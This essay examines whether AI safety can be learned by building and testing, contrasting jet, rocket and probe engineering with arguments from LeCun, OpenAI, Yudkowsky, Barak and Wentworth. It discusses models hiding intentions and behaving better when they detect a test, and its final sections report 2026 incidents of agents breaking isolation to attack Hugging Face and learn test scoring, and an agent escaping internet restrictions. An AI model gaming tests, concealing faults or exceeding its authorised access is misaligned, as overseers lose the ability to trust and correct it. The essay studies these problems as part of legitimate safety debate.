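People make the path claim about safety too. Nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system more capable than its developers reliably pursues the goals they intend, a problem researchers call alignment. Optimists expect engineers to learn how to do this in the usual way, by building systems, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it.

For AI safety, the claim also has to be that building and testing will work in time, because a method of controlling a dangerous AI has to exist before the AI does. By contrast, if engineers had taken until 1975 to make the F-1 rocket engine burn steadily, Apollo would only have been late.

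### Jet engines

Yann LeCun argued in 2017 that useful machines usually come before the theory behind them, and he expects AI safety to be worked out the same way. TechSpot quotes him comparing questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built one yet (Frank Whittle applied for a patent that January, but no turbojet ran until 1937), yet engineers eventually made them "incredibly reliable and safe". In a TIME interview, LeCun adds that nobody would put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it.

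LeCun calls AI safety a complicated engineering problem that nobody has begun to solve, because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system. He proposes building in objectives and limits that the system cannot break, and thinks choosing them would be somewhat like drafting laws for people. Legislators often discover a loophole only after somebody has used it, so the comparison is less reassuring than he intends.

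TIME added a note to the interview saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made flying safe. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. After one broke up in the air in January 1954, the airline grounded its Comets. Engineers guessed that a fire was to blame and made dozens of changes. Flights resumed in March, and a second Comet broke up 16 days later.

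Investigators then pressurised a whole Comet repeatedly in a tank of water until its cabin split from metal fatigue. In De Havilland's fatigue tests before the crashes, a cabin had survived more than 15,000 simulated flights, but the two aircraft that crashed had made only about 1,300 and 900. Engineers had earlier put the test cabin under much higher pressure, which happened to make its metal more resistant to fatigue. LeCun is right that engineers made jets safe by refining them, but they needed the crashes to learn that their test was misleading.

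### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes a more detailed case. The company used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden leap, so it treated early models with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. For example, it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can learn how to make the next one safe by watching how people use and misuse the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and says it also gives society time to adapt.

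The company describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, especially if the training method changes. It also accepts that some future models may be too risky to release widely, and says it might then test them in secure settings or limit them to trusted users.

LeCun and OpenAI both expect people to learn safety by building, but they disagree about what to build. LeCun thinks language models are an "off-ramp" from the road to human-level AI. OpenAI's argument depends on future systems resembling today's, so if LeCun is right, OpenAI may learn little from language models about the systems that will eventually matter.

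Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He had worked on the release of GPT-2 and said that releasing it in stages was already iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the post biased OpenAI towards releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would be a bad rule for a technology whose dangers may be hard to prove in advance.

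### Aiming at the Moon without Newton

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, published in 2018 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, is a dialogue about engineers who try to reach the Moon without calculus or Newtonian mechanics. They already have aircraft and simple rockets, and Alfonso expects pilots to point a "spaceplane" at the Moon and steer as they go. Beth replies that nobody can describe any path that ends there.

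A trip to the Moon takes about three days, during which the Moon moves some 265,000 kilometres, or 76 times its width. Alfonso suggests aiming ahead of it, which would help, but he still doesn't know how gravity bends a rocket's path.

Beth is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will launch spaceplanes from cannons. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who understood enough to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She hopes mathematics will raise the chance of a successful landing above roughly zero, but she doesn't expect it to guarantee one, and pilots would still have to steer.

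The dialogue explains well why a team might need theory before it can learn much from tests, but not why Alfonso's colleagues couldn't launch rockets, watch them curve and work out the theory from that. Real Moon missions needed both theory and repeated attempts. The Soviet probe Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 kilometres in January 1959, and NASA's first six Ranger probes failed before the seventh sent back close-up pictures in 1964. The engineers knew Newton's laws but still needed several tries, and they were able to try again after each failure.

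### Faults nobody can reach

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI developers may not get several tries. Steven Adler's review quotes their description of a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it could do both. Ideas that developers can test only before the gap have to work after it.

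The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair by hand after launch. Yudkowsky develops the comparison in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and they never regained contact.

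NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought fuel and oxidiser had probably leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the eleven-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could not have reproduced that long a period of weightlessness in a vacuum chamber on Earth.

Viking 1 can also be used as evidence for the other side. It was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it worked there for six years on a mission planned for 90 days. Yudkowsky could answer that its engineers knew the relevant physics almost exactly, whereas nobody has nearly as good an understanding of how an AI system thinks. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, points out that the AI problem is also worse because NASA can replace a lost probe for a few hundred million dollars.

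In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, disputes the sharp gap. He notes that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors and spacecraft that worked, which is another case of selection bias, this time towards failure.

Barak expects AI to improve gradually, passing human level in different skills at different times. If AI systems develop hidden goals, he expects these goals to cause visible and increasingly serious failures long before any system could kill everyone. For no such failures to appear, successive generations of models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He concedes that people might explain the failures away and so miss every chance to fix the problem.

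One reply to his post states the opposing worry more precisely. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide their intentions above some level of ability, X, and could take control above a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study dishonest systems only below X, but their safety methods would have to work at Y. Gradual progress from X to Y would not help if nobody could detect the dishonesty along the way. Barak's argument holds if X is close to Y or above it, but nobody has measured either level.

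### How feedback breaks down

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people will probably survive if they can see what is wrong with AI and keep correcting it, a premise LeCun could accept. He concludes that researchers should concentrate on cases where this process fails. The best-known causes of failure are a sudden jump in ability and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive, but he thinks more ordinary causes are also likely.

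In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have as many problems as before. Wentworth thinks AI developers do something similar when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, because this removes the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook.

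People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works perfectly and he shares the plans, but somebody later realises that it is easy to turn into a bomb. Asking the AI for warnings would help only if he could tell good warnings from bad ones. If one adviser had told a medieval lord that a strange powder would explode, and another had told him that it would let him see distant places, the lord would have had no safe way to tell who was right.

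Some goals are hard to test. Wentworth quotes an example from another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano. A campaigner can learn by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants.

His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly poisoned people. He says its problems would have taken decades of large-scale use to detect. That is true of the damage to children's brains, but there were earlier warnings. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, a year after it went on sale, and doctors publicly warned about exhaust fumes in 1925. American drivers could buy leaded petrol until 1996. The feedback was incomplete, and the companies selling the petrol had good financial reasons to discount it.

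Wentworth tends to treat trial and error as something that either works or fails, but engineers can sometimes make a problem easier to test. For example, the F-1's engineers set off bombs in a running engine to provoke a rare fault.

### An engine can't recognise a test

Both sides could agree that trial and error makes a technology safe if people notice its failures, survive them and see in tests what would happen in use. They disagree about whether advanced AI will meet these conditions:

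| Condition | Engine on a test stand | AI system that may recognise a test |
|---|---|---|
| People notice failures | Instruments record the pressure, and a burned injector is hard to miss | The system may hide a failure, or nobody may know what to look for |
| People survive failures | An explosion destroys the engine and perhaps the stand | People have survived every failure so far, but a far more capable system might be impossible to stop |
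| Tests resemble use | Mostly, though frost hid a fault in a Saturn V fuel line | The system may behave well because it is in a test |

The biggest difference is in the last row. The frost happened to hide the fault from NASA's engineers, who could find it by repeating the test without frost. But a model that can detect when it is being tested may also detect an improved test.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by lying or secretly breaking rules. Covert behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

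Suppose, for example, that a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but otherwise misbehaves 1% of the time. If it detects 90% of tests, developers will see misbehaviour in 0.1% of them. If further training makes it detect 99% of tests, they will see it in only 0.01%. The developers will think they have made the model ten times safer, but it will still misbehave 1% of the time in ordinary use.

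Developers can also monitor ordinary use, as iterative deployment recommends. That helps if the failures are noticeable and mild enough to survive.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal trial of a model built to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, used the failures to design new tests, and began monitoring each task from start to finish before restoring limited access. The company said the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

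OpenAI published this on 20 July. The same day, it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to reports that OpenAI and METR published in August, the agents were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity test. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

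In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

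Supporters of iterative deployment can say that people noticed these failures, survived them and responded. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release. The year's events also support Barak's prediction that AI systems would fail visibly before they became capable of killing everyone.

Critics can point out that OpenAI's tests missed the first failures, and that the victim of the July attack disclosed it before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. The attack also came from a test, where failures are supposed to be safe. The September incident happened 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run under stronger controls. OpenAI had evidently not learned enough by August to prevent the next failure, much as the changes to the Comet did not prevent the second crash.

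Neither side can use these incidents to settle whether AI systems will hide more serious failures, because they include only the failures that somebody noticed. Developers could estimate how many they missed by planting faults. If monitors catch 90 of 100 planted faults and also find 18 real ones, there are probably about 20 real ones in all. But this assumes that real faults are no harder to find than planted ones, which would be false if a system were trying to hide its faults.

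In September OpenAI also called for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one would address Brundage's complaint, because developers would have to show that a system is safe instead of waiting for someone to prove it dangerous.

Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. Britain's Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Anyone writing a safety case for an AI system could not rely on such a long record, and would have to show that the system behaves the same way whether or not it detects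 that it is being tested.
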